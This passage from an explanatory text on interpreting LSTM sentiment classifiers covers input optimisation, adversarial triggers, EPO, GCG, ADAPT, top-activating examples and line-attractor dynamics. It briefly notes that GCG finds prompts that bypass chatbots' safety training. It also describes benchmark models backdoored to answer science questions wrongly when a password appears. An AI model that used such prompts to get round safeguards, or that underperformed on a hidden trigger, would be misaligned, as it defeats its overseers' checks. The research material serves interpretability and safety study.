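This is the slope from the Gumbel-softmax formula without the factor p_v, so a word can be considered even if its current weight is zero. After one forward and one backward pass, the procedure scores the whole vocabulary with one dot product per word. Lopes's vocabulary has 25,000 words, each represented by 100 numbers, so the scoring takes 2.5 million multiplications, fewer than his network uses to process three words.

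The estimate extrapolates linearly from the slope at w, sometimes over a long distance. The two-dimensional LSTM unit from the earlier example shows that this can be very inaccurate. At (1, 1) its activation is 0.444 and its gradient is (0.111, 0.143). Suppose the vocabulary contains three possible replacements.

| Replacement | Estimated activation | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|
| (10, −2) | 1.02 | 0.091 |
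| (3, 3) | 0.95 | 0.706 |
| (5, 1) | 0.89 | 0.555 |

All three estimates exceed 0.762, the highest activation this unit can have after one word. The replacement with the highest estimate is actually the worst of the three and would lower the activation, because its second number, −2, nearly closes the output gate. Sato and colleagues divided the corresponding product by the distance between the words, which treats near and far words equally. The estimate here omits that division, so it tends to favour distant words, for which it is least reliable.

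Researchers therefore use it only to shortlist the few most promising candidates. They run the network on each, keep the one with the highest actual value, and repeat for the next position. In this example, a shortlist of three would have found (3, 3), while a shortlist of one would have led to the wrong choice.

### What the search found in an LSTM sentiment classifier

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this kind of search to find a few words that would make a sentiment classifier wrong about almost any text when placed in front of it. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each text forwards and backwards. They trained it on the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and it classified 86.4 per cent of sentences correctly.

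Wallace and colleagues' search targeted the classifier's average error over a batch of real sentences from one class. Lopes had optimised a single word with the LSTM's memory empty, but this search had to find words whose effect lasts regardless of what follows them. It started from "the the the" and checked 20 candidates at each position. Wallace and colleagues excluded any word that appeared on a list of known sentiment words, because the search would otherwise have returned obvious answers such as "amazing".

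The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes" for turning positive sentences negative. Placing these words in front of positive sentences lowered accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. For the opposite direction, it returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6 to 23.6 per cent. On positive sentences, accuracy fell to 46 per cent with a single word and to 13 per cent with ten.

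These phrases are real inputs with a measured effect on a sentiment LSTM, so they don't need to be interpreted through their nearest words. They show that words with no obvious sentiment can outweigh the opinion expressed in most sentences. It is harder to say what the LSTM had learned. "Comedy" is a genre, Fiennes is an actor's surname, and Blutarsky is a character in the film *Animal House*. Such names may have occurred in only a few training sentences, mostly of one class, and the network may have learned the association. Wallace and colleagues did not test this for sentiment. Several random restarts gave triggers of similar strength, so many other words would also work. Because the search excluded sentiment words, these words are not the classifier's strongest cues.

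They did carry out such a test on another task, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one network labelled 99.43 per cent of the pairs in which it did follow as contradictions. To see whether the training data explained this, they used pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

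which is high when a word occurs with a class more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction. The relation also held in reverse. When they picked words by their PMI alone and used them as triggers, accuracy on the same pairs fell below 4 per cent for "no", "tv" and "naked". In this case the search had found a real regularity in the dataset.

The same check would be easy to make for "fiennes" and "blutarsky", but it would need much lighter smoothing. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count to keep rare words from getting extreme values. A name that occurs five times in negative sentences and once in positive ones would then count as 105 against 101, which looks like no association, though a sentiment LSTM could still have learned from those six sentences.

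Wallace and colleagues also compared their search with one that takes a small gradient step in the embedding space and then moves to the nearest real word. This alternative converged more slowly, so they used the first-order estimate throughout.

### Asking for readable text

"Zoning tapping fiennes" isn't a phrase that anyone would write. Longer searches produce stranger results, since almost all sequences of words are gibberish and the search has no reason to avoid them. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a reward for fluency. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), maximises

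L(t) = a(t) − λ · H(t)

where t is a sequence of tokens, a(t) is the activation, and H(t) is its cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy, and λ sets how much fluency counts.

EPO builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding prompts that bypass chatbots' safety training. GCG picks a position at random, draws replacements from the tokens with the best first-order estimates, and keeps the best result after running the model on each. EPO does this for eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. At every step, it generates 32 variants of each prompt, pools them, and keeps the best-scoring variant for each λ. The resulting prompts range from readable text with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation. Because the search often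 gets stuck, EPO discards all but one of the prompts every 30 steps.

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, using prompts of 12 tokens. One neuron in its second layer shows the trade-off between readability and activation. A fairly readable fragment about "discoursing agencies" gave an activation of 2.59. The highest activation, 6.71, came from a string to which the model assigned a probability about 2,000 times lower per token.

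One neuron in the tenth layer responds to "for example", "i.e." and "eg", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". It responds even more strongly to combinations like "example f.ie.", which suggests that it adds up evidence from several separate patterns. A corpus search would be unlikely to find that combination. EPO's prompts that were as fluent as typical real text reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the highest-activating passages from 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

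The results vary widely from run to run. In 60 runs on this neuron from different random prompts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Thompson and colleagues report that activations above about 5 almost always come from phrases about examples, while many other prompts produce lower activations. A researcher whose only run ended at 2.4 could not have known that this was the "example" neuron. Repeated runs are therefore at least as important here as in an embedding search.

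EPO's advantage over corpus search also depends on how fluent the prompts must be. In another experiment, the task was to find prompts that pushed Pythia's internal activations as far as possible along randomly chosen directions. EPO went furthest when any text was allowed. When prompts had to be about as predictable as real text, a corpus search over 100 million tokens did slightly better.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

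Later work has mostly moved from neurons to the latents of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a language model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. Each item, or latent, ideally corresponds to one recognisable feature, which makes latents better targets than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, applied EPO to latents of Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and obtained moderately interpretable prompts.

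*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on 205 latents and added two improvements to EPO. EPO changes one token at a time, so it can't reach a better phrase if every single-token change towards it makes the prompt worse. In one variant, the language model GPT-4o periodically generates new prompts based on EPO's current ones, and EPO then refines them. The other variant, EPO-Inpainting, keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and uses a language model that can fill gaps in a text to rewrite most of the rest.

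The comparison included only outputs with cross-entropy in a range typical of human text. EPO-Inpainting gave a higher activation than standard EPO for 60 per cent of latents and a lower one for 37 per cent. It gave a higher activation than the best passages from a training corpus for 96.9 per cent of latents, and standard EPO did so for 95.1 per cent. In one case, an automatically written description of a latent misled GPT-4o, which was using it to write prompts. The EPO methods corrected this interpretation by finding that the latent responds mainly to the number "1".

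*ContextBench* also includes models deliberately made to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appears. When the password was the single token "flower", EPO recovered it in 5.1 per cent of attempts and GCG in 2.5 per cent. Neither method recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Graham and colleagues explain that half a password has no effect, so a search that changes one token at a time gets no signal until the phrase is complete. The problem is probably less severe for phrases in reviews, since "waste" probably lowers a sentiment score even without "of time".

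Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) developed the newest method of this kind, ADAPT, after studying why GCG and EPO get stuck. ADAPT first builds many short texts by adding tokens that are likely under the language model and keeping the texts with the highest activation. It then improves the best ones, half the time with tokens chosen using the gradient and half the time with tokens predicted by the language model. It keeps three separate groups of texts so that one early success doesn't crowd out the others. On 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4 per cent and a higher one than EPO for 78.6 per cent.

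In their ADAPT experiments, GCG beat EPO on 63.2 per cent of latents, which appears to contradict *ContextBench*, where EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent. The results probably differ mainly because *ContextBench* excluded unreadable outputs, which are most of what GCG produces, while Cardoso and colleagues counted activation alone. They also gave GCG six independent attempts, while EPO's prompts tend to become variants of one another.

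Cardoso and colleagues also checked how good the first-order estimate is. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, those near the top of the list were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than those near the bottom, although the largest improvements did come disproportionately from the top. Many tokens that improved the prompt had poor estimates, particularly punctuation and formatting. Chance also affects the result. When they ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20 per cent of the highest value found in real text.

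They added a fluency penalty to GCG, and larger penalties led to lower activations. Three people then rated how clearly prompts for 60 latents showed what each latent responds to. Surprisingly, a moderate penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, and ADAPT's prompts scored higher than GCG's with or without the penalty. One of the raters was an author, and the raters used descriptions that the authors had written, so the ratings aren't fully independent evidence. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that more natural text is easier to interpret, but it doesn't settle whether a higher activation makes for a better explanation.

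Mixtures of words are still used too. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimises a probability distribution over tokens to find a label for a feature, rather than an input that activates it. A language model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active, and gradient descent adjusts the label to make the predictions more accurate. To find inputs, the usual approach is now to start with real tokens and use gradients to choose replacements. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) presents this as the remedy for the failures of nearest-word reading.

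### What this would take for a sentiment LSTM

Nobody seems to have used EPO or its successors on an LSTM sentiment classifier. EPO needs a language model that splits text into the same tokens as the classifier, and a sentiment LSTM can't serve as one because it doesn't predict words. One could train a small language model on the 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the IMDB dataset, using the classifier's vocabulary.

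The first-order estimate may not be needed for Lopes's LSTM, which is small enough to test every word. The estimate saves time in Gemma 2 2B, which has more than 2,000 times as many weights. For a ten-word phrase, testing all 25,000 words in each position means running the LSTM on 250,000 phrases, or about 2 trillion multiplications. That takes about a fifth of a second at the ideal speed of 10 trillion multiplications a second assumed earlier for corpus search. This search would always find the best single replacement, so it would avoid both the noisy estimates that Cardoso and colleagues measured and the early loss of words like "hands".

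A search that changes one word at a time could still get stuck when two words have to change together. Trying all 625 million pairs of words in two neighbouring positions would take between one and nine minutes at the same speed, depending on how many later words the network has to process again. A search that usually changes one word and occasionally tries every pair would be slow on real hardware but feasible, and it would need no gradients.

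## Is an optimised input better evidence than real text, and how can a reading be tested?

A search such as EPO builds its own text. A simpler method is to run the classifier over real reviews and look at what makes a unit respond.

Optimisation can help separate features that always occur together in real text. If every passage that strongly activates a unit ends in "I give it 8/10", the unit may be responding to the rating, to the word "give", or to the review being nearly over, and collecting more such passages won't show which. Optimisation can try inputs that aren't in the corpus, and may find that "8/10" alone activates the unit just as strongly, in which case the other words aren't necessary. This is why Olah and colleagues preferred optimised images to existing ones for finding causes.

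The same freedom makes it doubtful whether the result matters in use. When Baeumel and colleagues plotted their optimised vectors for BERT alongside the vocabulary, the two occupied separate parts of the embedding space. Real passages show responses that do occur and, unlike optimised inputs, how often they occur.

Real text can be edited, however. Deleting "8/10" from a real review to see whether the activation drops separates the rating's effect from that of the words around it, and the input stays close to ordinary language. Optimisation is therefore most useful for suggesting a cause that nobody had thought of, which is then best checked with edited real text.

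### Reading a recurrent network on real text

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, ranked passages by activation, a method they call top-K contexts. They fed image captions word by word to two GRUs, one predicting the next word and the other the features of the photograph, and recorded every hidden unit's activation after each word. For each unit, they listed the words leading up to the positions where its activation was highest. One unit in the next-word GRU had top contexts such as "engine car traveling" and "watches cars racing", in which a verb of travel follows a vehicle. This pattern combines topic and grammar, and would be hard to see in the nearest words to a single optimised vector.

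The method also takes little compute, but it uses very few of its results. The 25,000 IMDB test reviews contain nearly 6 million positions, so a list of the top 20 covers about one in 300,000.

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* instead displays a whole passage, colouring each character by the value of one memory cell. The LSTMs predicted the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. One cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Both a top-K list and activation maximisation would probably point to the beginning of a line, but neither would show the gradual fall, which tracks how long the line has become.

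Someone still has to look through hundreds of cells for one that makes sense. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted a description of every unit, including those with no obvious meaning. They measured how much a unit changes, on average, when the network reads a given word:

response to w = average of (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) over all positions t where the word is w

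For an LSTM, the expected response to a word is the average change in the cell state C, used in place of the hidden state h, when the model reads that word. If "excellent" moves a cell from 0.10 to 0.35 in one review and from −0.20 to 0.15 in another, the changes are 0.25 and 0.35, and the expected response is 0.30. This average covers the contexts in which reviewers use the word, in proportion to how often each occurs, whereas a one-word search tests the word only with an empty memory.

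The average has two weaknesses. It can hide a strong but occasional effect. If "4" lowers a cell by 0.8 when it is a rating and does nothing otherwise, and one "4" in ten is a rating, the expected response is only −0.08. Ming and colleagues therefore also plot the spread of the changes. The other weakness follows from the LSTM equations, which give

Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁ = iₜ · C̃ₜ − (1 − fₜ) · Cₜ₋₁

The last term measures how much the old memory fades. With an old value of 0.8 and a forget gate of 0.9, the cell falls by 0.08 even if the word adds nothing. A neutral word that tends to follow praise could therefore appear to count against praise.

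The method found a fault in a sentiment model. Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 hidden units on 20,000 short Yelp reviews, and noticed that obvious negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the words it responded to most. The training data contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data by repeating negative reviews and retrained the network, the missing words appeared, and test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent. The two accuracies may not be comparable, because Ming and colleagues don't make clear whether the second test set was also balanced. The appearance of the missing words is better evidence, because it is what we would expect if the imbalance had caused their absence.

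### Top examples that change with the collection

Real text can mislead too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have been confident in a clear reading that did not fit the others.

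To find out how common this is, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sentences were for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the layer's neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
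|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The sentences that most strongly activate a neuron usually share a pattern, far more often than random sentences do. But random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent it. Across the study's four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

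Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, so the top sentences for a direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, so the few at the edge of a region resemble each other whatever the direction represents. People also see patterns readily, some more than others. One annotator recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

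Some neurons did track the same thing in all four collections of sentences. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

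For an LSTM trained on film reviews, a reading that holds only for film reviews is good enough if the classifier never sees anything else. It becomes a problem when someone applies it to other kinds of text. For example, a unit whose top passages all contain ratings such as 7/10 might respond to any number with a slash in it, and film reviews contain too few dates and fractions to show the difference.

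Optimised inputs don't depend on a test collection, so they avoid the first cause. The other two still apply to a nearest-word list.

### Does a higher activation make a better example?

Both optimisation and top-K contexts assume that high activation indicates importance. This assumption, which Kádár and colleagues state openly, can fail. Suppose ratings raise a unit to 0.7 but occur in 1 per cent of reviews, while mild praise raises it to 0.3 and occurs in 40 per cent. Every top example will contain a rating. But mild praise contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the unit's average activation, about 17 times as much as ratings, which contribute 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, so the unit's influence on most verdicts comes from praise.

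*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) raises the same concern about optimised images, which may miss a feature that brings a unit to 70 per cent of its maximum. One remedy for text is to sample passages from the whole range of activations, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with their five groups. If a unit measures praise, passages from the middle of its range should contain moderate praise.

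High values can also occur on inputs that contain no evidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) started with real inputs and repeatedly removed the least important word, as estimated from the gradient, for as long as the network gave the same answer. One network had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph of text. It still answered correctly when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

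This was typical of the three tasks Feng and colleagues tested, all with networks that read text through LSTMs. The shortened inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. Unlike the networks, people did much worse when questions about a paragraph were shortened, and their accuracy fell from 81 to 32 per cent. When asked to choose between a shortened input and one with words removed at random, they chose each about equally often on most of the tasks. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis on the IMDB reviews, but give no figures.

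They blame overconfidence. Training rewards high confidence in the right label on complete texts and never includes a text that deserves no label, so the network doesn't learn to lower its confidence when the evidence is removed. They then trained the networks further to give uncertain predictions on the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Further training on randomly shortened inputs did not help. Because the extra training changes the network, it can't be used to explain a classifier already in service.

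The probability of 0.98 that Lopes obtained from one artificial word is weak evidence for the same reason. His LSTM was trained on reviews of about 230 words, so nothing in its training pushed it towards an uncertain output for a single vector. His one-word corpus search has the same problem. Different networks sometimes also share a confident answer on a fragment. In one of the tasks, a network of a different design gave the same answer as the original network on 81 per cent of the fragments found with the original. Both may have learned the same accidental regularities from their shared training data, which would make the fragments informative about the data even though people find them meaningless.

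### Can people predict the network from the examples?

If an example explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new input. Borowski and colleagues tested this on an image network. Participants saw images that strongly activated or suppressed a feature map (a group of units that look for the same pattern in different places), then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the examples were images optimised with Olah and colleagues' method, and 92 per cent of the time when the examples were real photographs. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On correct trials, they also answered almost four seconds faster with real photographs.

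Optimised images therefore help, but less than photographs do. This held for both experts and laypeople, even for feature maps chosen because their optimised images looked especially clear. With only one example instead of nine, and no suppressing images, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for optimised images and 73 per cent for photographs.

The design does favour photographs somewhat, because the test images were photographs too and participants could compare photographs with photographs. Each pair came from the extremes of the feature map's range, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could predict moderate activations. It also doesn't show whether they could pick out the part of a picture that causes a response.

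*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a later experiment that tried to measure causal understanding in 191 participants. Each test pair showed the same photograph with different parts covered, and one group saw no visualisations. In a pilot with 42 people, even the group without visualisations chose correctly in 83 per cent of trials under one way of placing the covers. Without that group for comparison, 83 per cent would have looked like a success for the visualisations.

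These results are about vision and may not carry over to text. Nine passages take longer to read than nine pictures take to look at, and an optimised string of words is usually harder to understand than an optimised picture. The evidence from text is slight. Three people rated prompts for Cardoso and colleagues, but they judged clarity and didn't predict anything. Four specialists used Ming and colleagues' tool to explore the two Yelp networks, and all four guessed correctly which one performed better, a result that would occur by chance one time in 16.

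Nobody seems to have run Borowski and colleagues' experiment on a text classifier, though it would be straightforward. Participants would see optimised phrases, the review passages that activate a unit most, or nothing, and then choose which of two unseen sentences activates the unit more. Each group would need to make about 175 judgements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 82 versus 92 per cent correct. The number would be somewhat higher in practice because judgements by the same person aren't independent.

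### Testing the claim that an LSTM responds to ratings

Lopes's finding is a good test case, but "this LSTM responds to ratings" could mean that a good rating raises the output, that any rating does, or that the network depends on ratings to classify whole reviews. Five tests would distinguish between these claims.

#### Many starting points

One test is to run the search from 100 random starts, with a penalty on vector length so that the starting values fade, and list the ten words nearest to each vector before and after. If ratings are near most of the end points but few of the starting points, the ascent leads towards them. If ratings appear near the end points of only a handful of runs, the target has several peaks, and ratings are one result among many. Another 100 runs downwards, towards "negative", should end near different words. If they also end near a mixture of good and bad ratings,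 the lists show that ratings affect the classifier's output, but not which ratings make it more positive.

#### Feeding the words back

One way to test a reading is to give the LSTM each of the nearest words as an input and record the score. The score for "3/10" would show, at least for one-word inputs, whether Lopes was right that any rating will do. The same test can compare the good ratings with words such as "excellent". If words like these score higher than the ratings, the nearest-word list leaves out what the network responds to most.

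#### Random vectors and an untrained network

One can also count how many of the 1,000 random vectors used as the baseline for closeness have at least four ratings among their ten nearest words. If 200 do, the crowding of the embedding table is enough to explain Lopes's list, but if only two do, something else must have led the search to the ratings.

Another test keeps the embedding table, replaces the LSTM's weights with random ones and repeats the whole search, with perhaps 20 different sets of weights. If ratings still appear regularly, they can't be something the network learned from the reviews. This test is slightly too easy to pass, because trained weights are larger and more structured than random ones. A network trained on the same reviews with shuffled labels would be a stricter control, because it has learned to fit reviews but not sentiment.

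#### Editing held-out reviews

The tests so far concern isolated vectors and words. Kádár and colleagues measured the importance of a word in context by deleting it and comparing the network's final hidden states, with the score

omission = 1 − cos(h_end(full sentence), h_end(sentence without the word))

Deleting "baby" from a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop changed the photograph that best matched the network's output to one of a grown man on a bed. For sentiment, it is better to measure how much deleting a word changes the score s, because the hidden state can change in ways that the final layer ignores, and the probability saturates.

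At least 12 per cent of IMDB reviews contain a rating, so the test set should provide about 3,000 such reviews. An experiment could delete the rating from one copy of each review and a random word from the same part of a second copy. Only the difference between the two effects can be attributed to the rating. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that near 9 per cent of BERT's predictions changed. With 3,000 reviews, a rate like that would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 6 for their 100 reviews.

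Appending tokens to reviews that have no rating shows what kind of input the network responds to. "24/7" is a control because it looks like a rating but isn't one.

| Effect of "8/10" | Effect of "3/10" | Effect of "24/7" | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the score | Lowers it | None | The network distinguishes good ratings from bad ones. |
| Raises the score | Raises it | None | Any rating counts as positive, as Lopes inferred. |
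| Raises the score | Raises it | Raises it | The network responds to numbers with a slash, not to ratings. |
| None | None | None | The response to a lone rating doesn't carry over to whole reviews. |

What happened with neuron 221 is a reason to repeat the insertions in restaurant reviews or letters of complaint. If an effect disappears there, it has more to do with film reviews, or their style, than with ratings in general.

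#### Retraining without ratings

Editing shows how the trained network responds to ratings, but not where that response came from. One way to find out is to remove every rating from the training reviews, retrain the LSTM and repeat the search. In the Yelp experiment, Ming and colleagues similarly changed the training data and checked whether the network's most important words changed with it. The new network should keep the original embedding table so that "8/10" still has a vector to test.

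Two networks trained on identical data can differ by chance, so the comparison needs several runs with ratings removed and several with an equal number of random words removed. Training is fast enough to allow this. Five passes through Lopes's 17,500 training reviews require about 5 × 10¹³ multiplications, which would take about five seconds at the ideal speed of 10 trillion a second, and perhaps minutes in practice.

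If ratings no longer appear in the results after the network is retrained on reviews without them, the original network had learned them from the reviews. If "8/10" still gets a high score, the embeddings must be the cause, most likely because its vector is similar to those of words in the positive training reviews.

The retrained networks also show whether ratings matter for accuracy, if it is measured on the 3,000 or so test reviews that contain a rating. If accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on those reviews and stayed the same on the rest, overall accuracy would drop by only 1.2 points, which is easy to mistake for chance variation between runs. Even on the reviews with ratings, a small drop would show only that a network can learn to manage without ratings, because the retrained network may rely more on other words than the original did.

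## What do optimised inputs miss about how an LSTM uses context?

Even if all these tests confirmed that an LSTM responds to ratings, they would reveal little about how it combines words. Lopes's search started with an empty memory and stopped after one word. Such a search gives "not" and "extremely" a single score each, although in a review they mainly change the effect of the words after them. It also can't show how word order affects the result, or how a network weighs praise at the start of a review against complaints at the end.

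Context often cancels a strongly charged word. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained LSTMs on sentences from film reviews, erased one word at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct label. In the left-to-right LSTM, "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had the largest effects. The words whose removal most helped a bidirectional LSTM included "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this" and "best" in a sentence advising viewers to lower their expectations. A one-word search might correctly show that "enjoying" raises the score, but it would not reveal this kind of error.

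### A running total of praise and blame

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) looked for the calculation that a whole network performs rather than the meaning of single units. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network on IMDB and Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and analysed the best network of each kind.

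Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the Yelp LSTM's state (the numbers the network carries from word to word). Before training, the state had varied in many more directions.

They then searched for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the next input is a vector of zeros. This search also uses gradients and keeps the weights fixed, but it adjusts the state h rather than the input, to minimise ‖h − F(h, 0)‖², where F is one step of the network. The roughly 500 fixed points they found for each network lay close to a single curve, which ran in nearly the same direction as the output weights, so the state's position along the curve largely determines the score.

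States near the curve move onto it, then barely move along it until the LSTM reads a word with sentiment. Researchers call such a curve a line attractor. Words like "amazing" move the state towards one end and words like "horrible" move it towards the other, so its position works as a running total of the sentiment so far.

To find out how long this total lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear one:

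Δhₜ ≈ J_rec Δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

Here Δh is the distance from the fixed point, J_rec is the table of slopes of the new state with respect to the old one, and J_inp is the same for the current word's embedding. Certain patterns of activity, the eigenvectors of J_rec, keep their shape from step to step and only shrink or grow, each by its own factor λ. A shrinking pattern falls to 37 per cent of its strength after

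τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

words. In the Yelp LSTM, τ was about 1,000 words for the slowest pattern and about 100 for the next two. Over a typical Yelp review of 175 words, the slowest pattern keeps 84 per cent of its strength and the next two keep 17 per cent. The slowest pattern also points along the line of fixed points, as a running total requires.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. Their linear approximation was off by about 10 per cent at each step, and these errors accumulated over a whole review, so it classified much worse than the real LSTM. But a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent less accurate than the LSTM, so counting words is enough to get most of the LSTM's accuracy.

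On the IMDB reviews, a bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word and ignores order, classified 88.53 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 86.93 per cent for an LSTM. Lopes's LSTM was less accurate than both, so its accuracy provides no evidence that it used word order. Shuffling the words of the test reviews would show whether it did. If its accuracy stayed the same, a one-word search would be missing less than one might fear.

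The shape of the attractor depends on the labels. According to *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), networks trained on ordered ratings keep two running numbers, one for sentiment and one for intensity. Later work, including *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), relies on this account.

### What ascent over several words should find

The linear approximation predicts what gradient ascent will return when it can adjust several words at once. If only the slowest pattern matters, the score after T words is approximately

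s ≈ constant + Σₜ λᵀ⁻ᵗ (u · xₜ)

where u is a single vector that combines J_inp, the slowest pattern and the output weights. Each word contributes its own term, and no term depends on any other word. With a limit on each vector's length, the best choice at every position is therefore a vector in the direction of u. Among real words, it is whichever word has the largest product with u, repeated T times. For a classifier that mainly counts, the ideal three-word input would be something like "masterpiece masterpiece masterpiece".

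The formula also indicates how much the gradient fades for early words. With τ at 1,000, the first word of a 20-word input keeps about 98 per cent of its effect through the slowest pattern, so gradient ascent on the score should still adjust it. Effects carried by the faster patterns fade more, which gives the last few words an advantage.

The approximation won't hold for long inputs. The score is computed from bounded units, so it can't rise forever. After ten copies of "masterpiece", the state may be further along the line than any real review would take it, and another copy may add almost nothing.

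Published searches partly fit the prediction. The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found for a bidirectional LSTM included "comedy comedy blutarsky", which repeats a word, and their longer triggers had stronger effects. In the image-caption GRU that Poerner and colleagues studied, the phrase that most activated one visual neuron was "propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight", mostly a list of related words with no grammar. Among phrases from real captions, "fighter jet flying in formation" activated it most. The optimised phrase doesn't repeat a word, though, so either a repeated word adds less the second time or the choice between words with nearly equal effects came down to random noise in Gumbel-softmax.

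But a repeated word doesn't show that the network only counts. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, invented a small language in which "awesome" is worth 2, "good" 1, "bad" −1 and "awful" −2. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the signs of the next four. They trained networks to keep the correct total over random sequences of 50 words.

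Consider what a search would find in a network that had learned this language perfectly.

| Five-word input | Total |
|---|---|
| awesome awesome awesome awesome awesome | 10 |
| extremely awesome awesome awesome awesome | 10 |
| not awful awful awful awful | 8 |

No five-word input scores above 10. Adding "extremely" raises the score only as much as adding another "awesome" would, and "not awful" uses two words to score the same as "awesome" alone. A search for the highest score could therefore return "awesome" five times even if the network handles negation without error.

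### How "not" changes the words after it

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then looked for such effects in real networks, mainly a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. When they shuffled the words of the test reviews, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, to roughly that of a bag-of-words model. So the GRU had learned more than the running total.

In both the made-up language and the real reviews, a modifier such as "not" pushes the state sideways off the line. This has little direct effect on the score, but it changes J_inp, the table that determines how the network responds to the next word. As the state returns to the line, the response goes back to normal.

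In an LSTM, a word with no sentiment of its own can reverse the effect of the next word, because every gate depends on the previous hidden state as well as on the current word. Suppose two units both store a positive value after praise and a negative value after criticism, but the output layer adds the first unit's value and subtracts the second's. Their input gates are normally at 0.9 and 0.1. If we ignore the output gates and the outer tanh, a word of praise with a candidate value of 0.5 then changes the score by about (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.4. If "not" leaves a hidden state that moves the input gates to 0.2 and 0.8, the same word of praise changes the score by about (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.3.

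To find modifiers without a prepared list, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fed each of the 10,000 most common words to the GRU from a point on the line and measured how much J_inp changed. Most words changed it very little. Those that changed it most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". "Worst" evidently both has strong sentiment and changes the effect of later words.

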